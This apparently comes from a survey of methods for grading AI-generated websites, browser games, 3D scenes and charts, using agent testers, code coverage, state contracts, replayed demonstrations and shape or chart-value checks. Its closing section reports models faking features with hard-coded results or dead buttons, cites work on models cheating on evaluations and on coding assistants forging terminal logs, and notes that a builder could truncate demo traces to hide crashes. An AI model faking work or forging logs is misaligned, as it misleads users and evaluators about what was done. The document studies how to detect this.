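The item and instance rates rank the models differently. GLM-5 passes slightly more items than Claude Opus 4.5 in both frameworks but completes fewer projects, so Claude's failures must be concentrated in fewer projects. The instance rate is more relevant for someone who wants a finished application.

The instance rate is also more sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because a small error rate per item can become a large one per project. The agent agreed with human experts on 94% of a sample of items, and a project has 4.3 items on average. If every disagreement were a working item that the agent rejected, and the errors were independent, about 23% of flawless projects would fail. That is a worst case, because the disagreements were mostly about visual quality and some were presumably faulty items that the agent accepted.

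WebCompass, by Lei and colleagues, has one agent both write tests and use the browser. The agent can look at the expense tracker, write a script that adds the lunch, and return to the browser if the result is unclear. Its choices still affect what gets tested, but a script leaves a more exact record than a series of clicks.

### Planning every action in advance

The Qwen Team considered a loop impractical for its own judge because each step needs another call to a model, and an early mistake can affect the decisions that follow. The interactive judge in *The Verification Horizon* therefore separates planning, acting and judging:

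1. A program opens the page and collects the accessibility tree, the state of the browser and the keys that the page responds to. The pipeline also produces a list of criteria, divided into critical points and details.
2. A model, the planner, writes the complete list of actions in one pass. It chooses from a fixed set of operations, such as clicking, scrolling, hovering, filling in a form and pressing a key.
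3. A Playwright server carries out the actions in order. It records the screen and saves a screenshot, any DOM changes and the console output after each action.
4. A judge model receives frames from the recording, the source code and the criteria, and gives the scores.

For the expense tracker, the plan might be:

```text
1  fill in the form: "Lunch", 12.50, Food
2  click "Add"
3  fill in the form: "Refund", -5, Food
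4  click "Add"
5  scroll to the chart
```

The plan suits a tracker whose form is visible from the start. If the form appears only after a click on "New expense", the planner has to guess what the fields are called. If a confirmation message covers the form after the second action, the third may fail, and the recording then contains no evidence about negative amounts. The judge can use the source code instead, but then it has the same weakness as a static judge.

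In a variant of the method, the planner also receives the checklist so it can target the requirements. On QwenWebBench, the team's internal set of 300 tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's Elo rating by about 15 points over the unguided version, and an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Max gained about as much. The artifacts were the same with and without the checklist, so presumably the unguided planner had left some working features untested and the judge had marked them down.

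### Cost, repeatability and error build-up

At 15 interactions per test and 6.4 tests per site, a loop like the one in *WebGen-Bench* can need roughly 96 model calls for one website, and later calls usually include a record of the earlier ones. The Qwen Team's pipeline needs about three calls, for the criteria, the plan and the verdict. The last call is long because it contains many frames and the source code, but the total cost should still be much lower.

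Human testers may not cost much more than agents. Lu and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least a minute per test, or 10.8 hours and $377.80 for all 647 tests, which is $3.74 per website. Lei and colleagues' agent cost between $1.02 and $4.66 per sample, depending on the model. The tasks are different and a minute per test is optimistic, so people are probably more expensive overall. But with a strong model as judge, the main advantage of agents is that many can work at the same time, day or night.

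Planning in advance has mixed effects on error build-up. Suppose an agent in a loop has a 2% chance at each step of a wrong turn from which it doesn't recover. It completes 90% of tests with 5 steps but only 74% of tests with 15. A planner that writes the same 5 actions also has to get them all right, and it has less information because it writes the fifth without seeing what the first four did to the page. Planning in advance prevents a misread screenshot from misleading the next decision, but it also removes the chance to notice that an action failed and try something else. A plan is likely to do better on a simple page where everything is visible from the start, while a loop is likely to do better on a page that reveals its controls gradually.

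Repeatability is where the separate stages help most. Because the recording is a fixed object, the Qwen Team could grade the same recordings several times and measure how much the judge alone varies. The team repeated each part of the process five times on QwenWebBench and computed the standard deviation of the resulting Elo ratings:

| What the team repeated | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.7-Max (intermediate version) |
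| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, including writing the artifacts | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Judging only | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Planning, acting and judging | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| The same, with the checklist given to the planner | 11.1 | 10.7 |

The team concludes that most of the variation for Claude comes from the artifacts it writes, and most of the variation for Qwen from the grading. Five repetitions are too few to support this, because a standard deviation of 10 measured over five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 6 to 29. Repeating the whole process includes repeating the judging, so it should normally produce at least as much variation as repeating the judging alone, yet for Qwen it produced only a quarter as much.

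It is safer to assume that one grading of a model is uncertain by roughly 10 points. The two models are about 40 points apart, so this uncertainty is too small to reverse their order. If two models were only 15 points apart, and each rating had a standard deviation of 11, a single grading of each would put them in the wrong order about one time in six. These ratings also pool 300 tasks, so individual verdicts could change from run to run without much effect on the total. Stable ratings are useful for a leaderboard, but they don't help much in determining whether a particular button works.

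### Working features that agents miss

WebDevJudge-Unit, the companion to *WebDevJudge*, consists of 502 cases in which a judge has to decide whether a single task is feasible on a given page. It allows a direct comparison between an agent that operates the page and a model that only reads the code:

| | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent operating the page | 82.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% |

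The agent missed nearly a third of the working features, while more than a quarter of the features that GPT-4.1 passed were broken.

The two judges err in opposite directions because they pass a feature on different evidence. The code reader only needs plausible code, which nearly all working features have, but so do many broken ones. The agent has to make the feature work, which means finding the right control, operating it correctly and recognising the result. A mistake at any of these steps makes a working feature look broken. The agent is less likely to pass a broken feature, because a fault in the page usually prevents the expected result from appearing.

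The agent can still be too generous. An expense tracker might show the message "Expense added" without adding anything, and an agent that checked only the message would wrongly pass it. To catch this, the agent would also have to check the total.

How an agent perceives the page also limits the defects it can find. An agent that reads only the DOM, like the one in *WebTestBench*, could easily miss a chart that covers the Add button. An agent that relies only on screenshots may miss errors in the data that don't change the screen.

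When an agent reports a failure, the fault may lie with the page or with the agent. The two main ways to reduce the chance that the agent is at fault are to give it more exact instructions and to measure how much of the artifact it has tried.

### A dependency graph of test steps

He, Hong and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Vision2Web*. They argue that a loose instruction such as "test the login function" leaves so much to the agent that two runs may test different things. Their benchmark has 193 website tasks and 1,255 test cases, and the tests for each website form a directed graph. Each node is a short procedure that brings the site into some state and checks it. An edge from one node to another means that the second depends on the first.

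Each functional node has three parts: an objective *O*, guided actions *A* and validation criteria *V*. The expense tracker might have these two nodes, with an edge from the first to the second:

| | Add a valid expense | Refuse a negative amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | A new expense updates the page | The form rejects invalid input |
| Guided actions | Enter "Lunch", 12.50 and Food, then submit | Enter "Refund", −5 and Food, then submit |
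| Validation criteria | The total is $82.50 and the Food bar has grown | The total is still $82.50 |

The edge records that a refusal is only meaningful if the tracker accepts valid expenses. At each node, the agent receives that node's *O*, *A* and *V*, along with the objectives and actions of all earlier nodes in the same sequence. It still looks at the page and decides where to click, so the test doesn't depend on a button's identifier. But the agent has no reason to explore other parts of the site.

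He et al. divide the graph into sequences of tests called workflows, which the grader runs separately. Tests that share a page or a function stay together, so that the agent doesn't have to log in or navigate to the same place repeatedly. Tests of different functions go into separate workflows, so that one failure doesn't spoil a long chain of later tests. On a shopping site, for example, browsing, the cart and the checkout each get their own workflow. This limits the build-up of errors but can't eliminate it, because testing the checkout still requires putting something in the cart first.

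Within a workflow, an early failure can still affect later verdicts, because the history lists the agent's intended actions but not whether they succeeded. If the lunch never registered, the second test would start from $70.00, and a criterion that names $82.50 would fail even if the tracker correctly rejected the −5.

The functional score is the share of functional nodes that pass, and separate nodes cover appearance. The method's weakness is the work it requires. For the 27 full-stack websites, which average 28 tests each, experts drafted the workflows from the requirements and prototypes, and Claude Code expanded them into specific actions and criteria. Guided actions, like selectors, can also be too specific. An instruction to click Add would confuse the agent if a correct expense tracker saved each entry automatically.

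### Code coverage as a guide

Liu and colleagues take the second approach in WebCraftBench, which has 369 user requests and 5,088 acceptance criteria. Their agent explores the application like a software tester, without seeing the criteria or the source code. The counters that they insert into the JavaScript record which statements have run, so after every action the grader can compute

coverage = (statements that have run at least once) / (all statements).

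Suppose the plain tracker has 120 statements. Opening the page runs 70 of them, or 58%, and adding the lunch runs another 35, bringing coverage to 88%. If three actions in a row don't raise coverage, the grader gives the code that hasn't run to a second model, which writes advice for the agent. Here the remaining statements might handle invalid amounts, so the advice would be to try a negative number. Exploration ends when the agent says it has finished, or after 100 steps.

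Liu and colleagues tested the effect of this advice on 360 applications by Claude Opus 5. The measure they report is function coverage, the share of functions that have run:

| | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median function coverage | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Applications below 90% | 139 | 99 |
| Applications at 100% | 38 | 52 |
| Applications below 70% | 17 | 15 |

The improvement is modest, mostly because the agent already explored well without advice. Liu and colleagues expect a larger benefit as models write more complex applications. The advice did little for the applications with the lowest coverage. Manual inspection showed that these were typically broken. For example, the opening page reported an error or an essential button threw an exception. Advice can't get an agent past such faults, which would also stop a human visitor.

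Coverage can therefore help tell a bad page from a bad test. If the code that adds an expense has never run, the agent may not have tried it. If the agent has clicked Add several times and the code still hasn't run, the button is probably not connected. Function coverage alone is a fairly weak measure, since a function counts as covered as soon as it starts. The function that adds expenses would count as covered after the lunch was added, even if nobody had tried a negative amount.

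Coverage also cannot detect code the model never wrote. The polished tracker has no code for adding expenses, so an agent could run every statement in it without seeing a single working feature. Only a check against the acceptance criteria can reveal that gap, and that happens in the next stage.

Before scoring, a program condenses the exploration into a graph. It merges pages whose cleaned-up DOM is identical into one state and links the states by the actions that led from one to another. A judging agent starts from this graph, searches the saved pages, screenshots and action records, and decides whether each criterion is met. It has to cite a specific step or state as evidence for every verdict, which makes the verdicts easier for a person to check.

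As in the Qwen Team's pipeline, the recorded evidence can be graded again. When Liu and colleagues switched the judge from Claude Opus 4.8 to Gemini 3.7 Flash, 130 of 136 pairs of models kept their order. Both judges graded the same exploration records, so this result doesn't show whether a second exploration would have led to the same scores.

An exploring agent that cannot see the criteria can discover faults that nobody thought to list, but it may also finish without having tried something on the list, and the judging agent works from the records instead of returning to the page. With 13.8 criteria per request on average, 100 steps allow about 7 per criterion. One request has 77 criteria, which leaves little more than one step for each. The Qwen Team's results favour showing the criteria, since ratings rose when the planner could see the checklist. A grader could explore freely first and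 then test any criterion for which the records contain no evidence.

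## Games, 3D scenes and data visualisations

Most browser games and 3D scenes, and many charts, draw on a canvas. The HTML of such a game may contain little more than this:

```html
<canvas id="game" width="1280" height="720"></canvas>
```

A script draws the player, the enemies and the score on this surface, so the DOM is the same on the title screen, in the middle of a fight and after the last level. Several of the methods described so far fail as a result. A scripted test can't look up a Start button that is only drawn on the surface. The probe in *I-WebGenBench*, which looks for DOM changes, could report that a working game doesn't respond to any input. Liu and colleagues merge pages with identical DOMs into one state, which could reduce a whole game to a single state.

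A grader can still use a screenshot, but it shows only one moment from one camera position. The grader can learn more by reading the program's variables, replaying recorded input, sampling frames from a video or, in a 3D scene, moving the camera.

### Reading the program's state

The most exact remedy is to have the artifact expose its variables. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026) does this for 2,026 tasks in Three.js, a JavaScript library for 3D graphics in the browser. The prompt requires the model to maintain a global object, typically `window.__3D_STATE__`, and lists the fields it must contain, such as coordinates, velocities and counters. The prompt omits the contract, a list of actions and expected changes that experts wrote for the task. For each action, the grader performs the click, key press or drag, copies the state object before and after, and checks the difference. If a task required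 a ball to lose a fifth of its speed at each bounce, the grader could read a speed of 5.0 before the bounce and 4.0 after it, values that no screenshot contains.

The contracts also need testing, so the benchmark's developers deliberately damage working programs, for instance by deleting a state update or changing a physical constant. If a damaged program still passes its contract, they revise the check or exclude the task.

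GPT-5.4 had the best score of nine models on the hardest tasks, with 27.8%. It passed 66.2% of the checks on whether the required controls and other features were there, but only 26.3% of the checks on what happens after an action. The paper also compares the contracts with three other graders on 1,434 outputs:

| Grader | Passed, all outputs | Passed, outputs with a contract score below 30% | Rank correlation with contract score |
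| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection of the DOM | 32.6% | 33.7% | −0.02 |
| Screenshot and a vision model | 2.7% | 3.2% | −0.07 |
| Agent that inspects the page and source in 8 steps | 49.7% | 45.6% | 0.11 |

Each grader passed the low-scoring outputs about as often as outputs in general, so a pass was almost useless for predicting the contract score. This is strong evidence that the graders and the contracts disagree, but weaker evidence that the contracts are right, because the comparison has no human verdicts. The contracts also require exact field names, so a working world that reports `speed` where the contract expects `velocity` would fail for the same reason as a working tracker with a button called `submitBtn`. Among 596 runs in which no transition passed, the most common main diagnosis (42.8%) was that the state object did not use the required field names or types. When the developers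 supplied state objects that Kimi K2.5 had left out, its score rose only from 18.2% to 20.1%, but that repair did not address misnamed fields.

An artifact can also report values that don't match what it draws. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the artifact's own reports. Its 247 tasks derive from 41 finished games in Godot, an open-source game engine. The coding agent labels its objects and variables, such as the player, a hazard or the health value, and the evaluator's code reads positions and contacts from the engine. To test a row of spikes, the code records contact between the player and a spike and checks whether the player loses health or dies.

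People labelled 1,200 statements about 100 of the generated games as correct or defective. The executable checks accepted 411 of the 452 correct statements and rejected 705 of the 748 defective ones, for a precision of about 91%. A vision model that judged from video accepted about 368 of the correct statements but also about 184 of the defective ones, for a precision of about 67%. Video was more useful for judging appearance, where a vision model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human ratings of 200 clips.

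### Replaying the builder's demonstration

A grader that plays an unfamiliar game has to work out the controls, the rules and some strategy before it can judge anything. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GameCraft-Bench*, give this job to the agent that built the game. Each of their 140 tasks describes a 2D game that the agent has to build in Godot, in one of 15 genres. Along with the project, the agent submits traces, which are lists of timed key presses and mouse events that show the game being played. Grading then takes four steps:

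1. The verifier launches the project. If the game doesn't run, or no trace is readable, the score is zero.
2. For each trace, the verifier starts a fresh copy of the game, replays the input and records a video.
3. It samples two frames per second from the video.
4. A multimodal model scores the frames against a hidden rubric of at most 24 items.

The items belong to four categories: core mechanics (*M*), content depth (*D*), functional visuals (*V*), which concern whether a player can read the state of the game, and art and presentation (*A*). For a game that runs,

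score = 0.15*M* + 0.35*D* + 0.15*V* + 0.35*A*.

Working rules therefore count for less than half as much as art. Luo and colleagues chose these weights because they want complete games, not bare prototypes, but *M* alone is a better measure for someone who cares mainly about working rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 41.5%, with 55.3% for mechanics and 36.9% for art.

At two frames per second, a red flash that lasts a tenth of a second when the player is hit will appear in a sampled frame only one time in five. *A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full recording and lets the judge request frames around particular inputs. Compared with frames sampled at a fixed rate, the requested frames gave better evidence for 60.5% of the rubric items. This should help most with brief effects, and also with delayed ones that a short fixed window would miss.

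### What a supplied demonstration can show

The traces give the verifier the same input every time, but the game plays out the same way only if its random numbers and timing also repeat. For example, a game that moves its character a fixed distance per frame runs at half speed on a machine that draws 30 frames per second instead of 60.

Requiring traces also makes the score depend on the model's ability to demonstrate its game. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2.2%, and Luo and colleagues report that it often ignored or violated the requirement to supply traces. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's five zero-scoring games all built successfully but came without traces. These zeros are accurate if the task includes the demonstration, but they are weak evidence about the quality of the games.

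The builder also chooses what the judge sees, so it can hide a crash in the third level by ending the trace after the second. The rubric limits the benefit, because content that never appears earns no credit. For some items, however, the verifier takes the best score from any trace, so an item that scores 1, 0 and 0 in three traces gets 1. Averaging, which the verifier uses for lasting qualities such as readability, would give 0.33. The best score is closer to what the game can do in favourable conditions than to what a new player would encounter.

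Human ratings of the replays can't test for this kind of selection, because the raters saw the same replays as the judge. In a small calibration on three genres, people gave Kimi K2.6's games 22.7% on average and the judge gave them 26.0%. The gap was largest for idle games, at almost 9 points. When the judgement was repeated ten times on fixed evidence, the average scores had standard deviations of half a point or less, so the judge's leniency is a consistent bias that repetition won't remove.

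Grading also requires checking whether the submitted input causes anything, because a trace could press keys at random while the game plays itself. Chen and colleagues run the game a second time for the same duration with no input, and count a demonstrated outcome only if it doesn't also occur in that run. This control could reject legitimate behaviour, such as money that accumulates on its own in an idle game, and it would not detect scripted motion passed off as simulation if a key press starts it. It needs only one extra run, though, so any grader of replays could add it.

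The grader can also decide what the builder has to demonstrate. Lee and colleagues derive about 20 scenarios from each of 100 long design documents for 2D browser games, and the builder supplies the input for every scenario once the game is finished. This split is sensible because the builder designed the controls and the grader can identify which situations matter, although a poor demonstration can still make a good game look bad.

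Replaying input from a reference game would take the choice away from the builder, but it works only if the two games behave almost identically. Suppose the character in the reference runs at 200 pixels per second towards a pit 300 pixels away, and the recorded input jumps after 1.4 seconds, at 280 pixels. If the character in a new version runs at 220 pixels per second, it will have reached 308 pixels by then and already be in the pit. Chen and colleagues start some routes by placing the player relative to important objects, so such differences add up over a shorter stretch, but they keep the reference's timing.

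This may help explain a large gap in the results. On games built from a short brief, Claude Opus 5 scored 81.0 for playability, which is based on the model's own demonstrations, and 27.6 for mechanics, which includes the reference routes. Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two scores also cover different requirements and the human labels suggest that most failed checks were real defects.

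### Playing the delivered game

*WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 111 tasks, each a specification for a browser game. A coding agent grades each game by playing it, rather than asking for a demonstration. The agent, Codex running a version of GPT-5.4, controls Chrome through Playwright. It receives the game's address and the same specification as the builder, plans what to test, and plays for up to two hours. It may consult the source code or internal state for diagnosis, but it must base its verdict on what happened in the browser. A game is excellent if it meets the main requirements fully and reliably, usable if the main path is playable despite lesser defects, and unusable otherwise.

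Five models appear in both this benchmark and the one with replayed demonstrations:

| Model | Godot games: average score | Browser games: usable or better | Browser games: excellent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.5% | 76.9% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 16.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.7% | 61.0% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.3% | 52.8% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (with reasoning, for browser games) | 2.2% | 62.2% | 12.6% |

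The first four models rank in the same order in both benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moves from last place to third by usable rate, probably in large part because it didn't have to submit a trace. The engines and coding tools also differ, so the table can't isolate the effect of the demonstration. The percentages in the first column aren't comparable with the others because the Godot score gives partial credit and the browser labels don't.

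Human reviewers played 43 of the browser games. At the highest reasoning effort, the agent agreed with them on whether a game was usable 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.7% at medium effort. These percentages are consistent with about 40 games having valid verdicts, so the true agreement rate at the highest effort could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. When all three labels were counted separately, agreement fell to 50.0%, mainly because the agent rated 12 games usable that reviewers had rated excellent. The excellent rates in the table may therefore be too low, and the usable rates are more trustworthy.

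The requirements that make a game hard to build may also make it hard to test. Across all builders, 73.7% of games in the easiest group of tasks were usable, but only 12.6% in the hardest. The hardest specifications have deeper rules, computer opponents or several players who must stay synchronised. The agent may have misjudged some of these games because it couldn't reach the relevant situations, and a sample of 43 games is too small to show whether it did.

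Some games move too fast for an agent to play in real time. A model that needs five seconds to choose its next action can test a chess game, but it can't return the ball in *Breakout*. Pausing the game between actions solves this if the grader can control the game's clock. Alternatively, a model can write a program that plays the game. In Lee and colleagues' method, this program reads the game's state through a shared interface and chooses each input by rules the model wrote in advance, so it can react at the speed of the game.

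The program first plays normally from the start. For a rule that normal play doesn't reach, the grader sets up the situation and lets the program test what follows. To check what happens when a submarine runs out of oxygen, for example, the grader can start the game with almost none left. The first round of normal play gave a conclusive verdict on 40.5% of the rules. A second round of normal play raised that to 41.0%, while a round with prepared situations and the same budget raised it to 48.5%. The main evaluation evidently covers more rules, since untested rules score zero and some models have playtest scores above 80%. The drawback of preparing situations is that a rule can pass even if no player could ever reach the situation in which it applies.

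Playing a game also corrects grades based on its source code. Play confirmed only 76.8% of the rules that a model had given full credit after reading the code. In the card game *Siege Deck 2D*, for example, the code seemed to limit the deck's size, but a player with a full deck could take a reward card without giving one up. Conversely, 25.7% of the rules that received no credit for their code worked in play.

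### Looking at a 3D scene from several sides

A 3D scene can look right from the opening camera position but have nothing behind the first row of trees. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) studies how to look for such gaps, using a single long prompt for a floating island of blocks with ten landscapes, moving water, weather, a day-night cycle, and four seasons. Five models each built one island in Three.js.

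The grader first fixes the random numbers so that reloading the page gives the same island. A model then edits a copy of the program so that the grader can set the time and the season. The grader takes an overview and four views from around the island. For close views, an agent moves the camera to each landscape in at most eight steps. The agent once saved a picture of the volcano as the swamp, so a second model identifies every close view without being given the name of the intended landscape.

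Close and wide views revealed different items. Of the 365 required items (73 per island), the judge saw 194 when it had the close views and 178 when it had only the overview and the four wide views. It saw 42 items only with the close views, including many of the animals, and 26 only with the wide views, including river mouths and mist.

A model also searched the source code for each item, and the grader accepted its finding only if the lines it quoted were really in the file:

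| | Visible in the images | Not visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code found | 184 | 105 |
| No code found | 10 | 66 |

The 105 items with code but no visible result could be features that never appear or features that the camera missed. To separate these cases, Bakshi removed five features from one island, mostly by leaving the code in place but never running it. A correct grader would give these features no points. A grader that only read the code gave them 5.44 of their 7.11 points, while one that used only wide images gave 1.67. The full grader, which awards half the points for code and half for images, gave 3.55. It did worse than the image-only grader because it still rewarded code that never runs. But removing features can only reveal false positives, and a grader that used only wide images would have more false negatives on small items. Individual verdicts were also unstable, with 7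 of 32 unmodified items graded differently between two runs.

Checking for motion takes more than one image, so the grader holds the camera still, takes four frames two seconds apart, and counts the pixels that change. The vision model reported falling rain in the jungle scenes by both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In Fable's scene, 38.4% of the pixels changed. None changed in Astra's, so it lost the credit. Because the count covers the whole frame, a drifting cloud could be mistaken for falling rain. The check is therefore more reliable for ruling out motion than for confirming a particular kind.

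Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest total, 211 of 280 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 200 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 149. The test used one prompt and one island per model, so only the larger gaps deserve much weight.

### Comparing shapes and arrangements

If the target is itself a 3D model, the grader can measure how far apart the two shapes are. This suits scripts for Blender, a 3D modelling program that Python code can control, because the script produces a mesh, a surface made of small polygons. The grader places many points on both surfaces. If *P* is the set of points on the target and *Q* the set on the artifact, the Chamfer distance is

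CD(*P*, *Q*) = (1/|*P*|) Σ<sub>*p*∈*P*</sub> min<sub>*q*∈*Q*</sub> |*p* − *q*|² + (1/|*Q*|) Σ<sub>*q*∈*Q*</sub> min<sub>*p*∈*P*</sub> |*q* − *p*|².

The first half finds the nearest artifact point for each target point and averages the squared distances, so it penalises missing parts. The second half does the reverse, so it penalises extra parts. Some versions leave out the squares.

Suppose the target is a table 0.7 m high, with 80% of the points on its top and 5% on each leg. One artifact lacks a leg. The points on the missing leg are between 0 and 0.7 m from the tabletop, the nearest remaining surface, so their average squared distance is 0.7²/3, or 0.163 m². They are 5% of the target's points, so the Chamfer distance is about 0.008 m². Another artifact has all four legs, but its top is 0.1 m too high. This adds 0.8 × 0.1² in each direction, or about 0.016 m² in total. The four-legged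 table therefore scores twice as badly as the three-legged one, even though it would stand and the other would fall over. Chamfer distance also ignores colour, and it is sensitive to position, scale and orientation, so the grader has to align the shapes first.

Image similarity across viewpoints fills part of that gap. The grader renders the target and the artifact from the same set of cameras, compares each pair of images with a measure such as SSIM or CLIP, and averages the results. A table in the wrong colour now loses points. But the average can hide a fault that is visible from only a few cameras. If a cabinet has no back, and the similarity is 0.6 in three of eight views and 1 in the others, the average is still 0.85. Also reporting the lowest similarity would make the missing back much easier to notice.

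Both measures need a complete reference, and many tasks don't have one. One task in *3DCodeFactory* (2026) is to build an interactive Baroque hall of mirrors from a single picture, which leaves open what lies outside the frame. The task has separate rubrics for appearance, specification and function, and each item scores 0, 0.5 or 1.

A grader can also check how objects in a scene relate to each other. Three.js keeps its objects in a tree called the scene graph, which does for a 3D scene some of what the DOM does for a page. Bakshi reaches it through a hook the library provides for developer tools, so the artifact doesn't have to expose anything. For "a lamp on the table", a rule could require the lamp's lowest point to be within 1 cm of the tabletop and its centre to be inside the table's edges. SceneEval, a 2025 benchmark of indoor scenes that Bakshi describes, covers object counts and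 relations as well as unstated expectations, such as that furniture is supported and doesn't overlap.

Such rules are exact only if the grader knows which object is the lamp, and generated scenes often contain unnamed meshes or build a whole landscape as one object. For the island, a model had to infer from the source code which landscapes touch each other, and fixed rules then compared its list with the prompt. On four islands with a known map, the model classified 61 of 76 pairs correctly (80%). Most errors were missed borders, so an island with a correct layout could lose points.

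*3DCodeVerse* (2026) has 100 prompts for Three.js objects. A vision model scores the results, but exact checks of how the parts of the mesh connect and move cap the score it can give. A chair leg that stops just short of the seat could look attached in every image, but a mesh check would find the gap.

### Recovering the values in a chart

Not every chart is opaque. Many libraries draw in SVG, a format in which each bar or line is a separate element in the DOM, and a grader can calculate the plotted values from the shapes. Two labelled marks on the axis are enough if the scale is linear. If value *v*<sub>0</sub> is at height *y*<sub>0</sub> and value *v*<sub>1</sub> at height *y*<sub>1</sub>, a bar whose top is at *y* has the value

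*v* = *v*<sub>0</sub> + (*v*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>) × (*y* − *y*<sub>0</sub>) / (*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose a version of the expense tracker adds up the total correctly, but its chart code reads each amount with `parseInt`, a JavaScript function that drops everything after the decimal point. After a visitor enters the $12.50 lunch, the total is $82.50, as it should be, and the chart contains these elements (abridged):

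```html
<line class="tick" y1="220" />  <!-- $0  -->
<line class="tick" y1="40" />   <!-- $60 -->
<rect class="food"      y="64"  height="156" />
<rect class="transport" y="130" height="90" />
```

SVG measures *y* downwards from the top, so the Food bar represents 60 × (64 − 220) / (40 − 220), or $52.00, but the Food expenses add up to $52.50. The Transport bar is correct at $30.00.

The error is hard to see, because the Food bar grew when the visitor added the lunch and is only 1.5 pixels too short. The scripted test described earlier would also miss it, since that test accepts any ratio of the bars within 0.02 of 1.75, and 52/30 is 1.733. After twenty such lunches, the bar would show $280 instead of $290. Checking the recovered value with a tolerance of $0.20 catches the missing $0.50 immediately. That tolerance still allows for charts that round their bars to whole pixels, which can be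 off by half a pixel, or about $0.17 here.

For real charts, the grader also has to apply any shift or scaling that the SVG gives to a group of elements, read pie charts from their angles, and recognise logarithmic axes. It should match bars to the data by label, since a chart may sort its categories, and check for missing, extra and wrong bars. VisEval, a 2024 benchmark in which models write Python code to chart the answer to a question about a database, parses the resulting SVG this way and compares its contents with the expected data.

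A chart on a canvas has no such elements, but the program usually passes its data to a plotting library, and the grader can wrap the plotting function in code that records the arguments. If the tracker called `drawBars(["Food", "Transport"], [52, 30])`, the record would show the same error as the SVG. ChartMimic, also from 2024, tests models on writing code that reproduces a picture of a chart. Its grader traces the plotting calls to compare text, layout, chart type and colours, but a model judges the plotted values by comparing the two pictures.

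The arguments of a plotting call show what the program passed to the library, which may differ from what the visitor sees. If the axis stops at $50, the library may cut off the Food bar even though the call contained the right number. SVG charts can have a similar problem because the D3 library attaches the original data to each element. A grader that read this data instead of the bar's height would miss an error in the scale. A chart with hard-coded values would pass either check until the data changed.

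Later benchmarks such as Vision2Code and IGenBench grade the rendered image. This works for charts drawn with any library, and it can catch overlapping labels or a legend that covers the data. It is a poor way to check exact values, because a judge that can overlook a missing bar, as one did in Vision2Code, would almost certainly miss an error of 1.5 pixels.

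## Detecting implementations that fake the target

A faked implementation shows the requested result without the logic that should produce it. The chart with hard-coded values is one example, and the polished tracker is a cruder one.

### Fakes, placeholders and sample data

A fake makes a missing feature look present. An unfinished tracker might instead have no chart, or a grey placeholder box that reads "Chart coming soon", and a visitor can see at once that the chart is missing. None of these versions deserves credit for the chart, but a judge working from a screenshot would probably give the fake some.

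Sample data is a separate matter, because the request may call for it. The expense tracker has to open with $40 of groceries and a $30 bus pass, so those amounts must be somewhere in the code. What matters is whether the page computes anything from them:

```html
<!-- Fixed inputs -->
<p id="total"></p>
<script>
const expenses = [
  { text: "Groceries", amount: 40, category: "Food" },
  { text: "Bus pass", amount: 30, category: "Transport" }
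];
showTotal(expenses);
</script>

<!-- A fixed result -->
<p id="total">$70.00</p>
```

Both versions display $70.00, but only the first can ever display anything else.

*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into grading rules. In the benchmark, a simulated user asks for a website over ten turns of conversation, and a web-browsing agent then checks the result against test cases. The agent must not fail a site because its data doesn't match the real world, or because of what its placeholder images and videos show. It must still judge how the media appear and respond. A video player with a placeholder clip can therefore pass, but not if its Play button does nothing.

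The same boundary can go into the builder's instructions. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had two models build 200 imitations of real websites for people to try out. The prompt asks for realistic local mock data and forbids connections to online services. The builder may imitate logins and saved data with ordinary variables and invent results when a task asks for the latest information. But it may not leave dead links, buttons that do nothing, or filters that don't affect the results. It must also submit a file that marks each requested workflow as implemented, partial or skipped. This lets a model disclose unfinished work, though a grader would still have to test whatever the file lists as implemented.

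*CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that builds mock applications for training computer-use agents, draws much the same boundary. Its mocks have no login, keep their data in the session, and replace network requests with changes to the page's own state. A message sent in a mock chat wouldn't reach anybody, but it should still appear in the conversation. As a general rule, an artifact may simulate data or services it can't access, such as live weather data or a payment service, but it has to compute everything else it can.

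### Credit doesn't depend on intent

A grader can call an implementation fake without proving that the model meant to deceive anyone. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes this view of cheating in general. It says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition doesn't depend on the model's motives.

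It is often impossible to tell from an artifact whether a failure was deliberate. The tracker whose script looks for `expense-form` when the form is called `expenseForm` contains an honest mistake, while the polished tracker may have been a deliberate shortcut. Neither can add an expense, so neither gets credit for that feature.

Wu and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a travel site with a personal itinerary and added "Add to Itinerary" buttons that did nothing. When a testing agent reported this, the model produced buttons that worked, so it had evidently been able to write the feature. It may have taken a shortcut the first time or not noticed that the buttons weren't connected. In another part of the study, models received sketches instead of text instructions. When they failed at a task they had completed from text, their most common error was to copy the layout without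 the function behind it, for example by drawing navigation arrows that didn't change the page. Misreading the sketch would explain this error without any intent to deceive.

Intent does matter when judging whether a model can be trusted to report on its own work. The evidence is what the agent did and claimed while working. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), for example, has a category for coding assistants that forge terminal logs or data fields to make a task look complete.

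### What a single rendered state can't show

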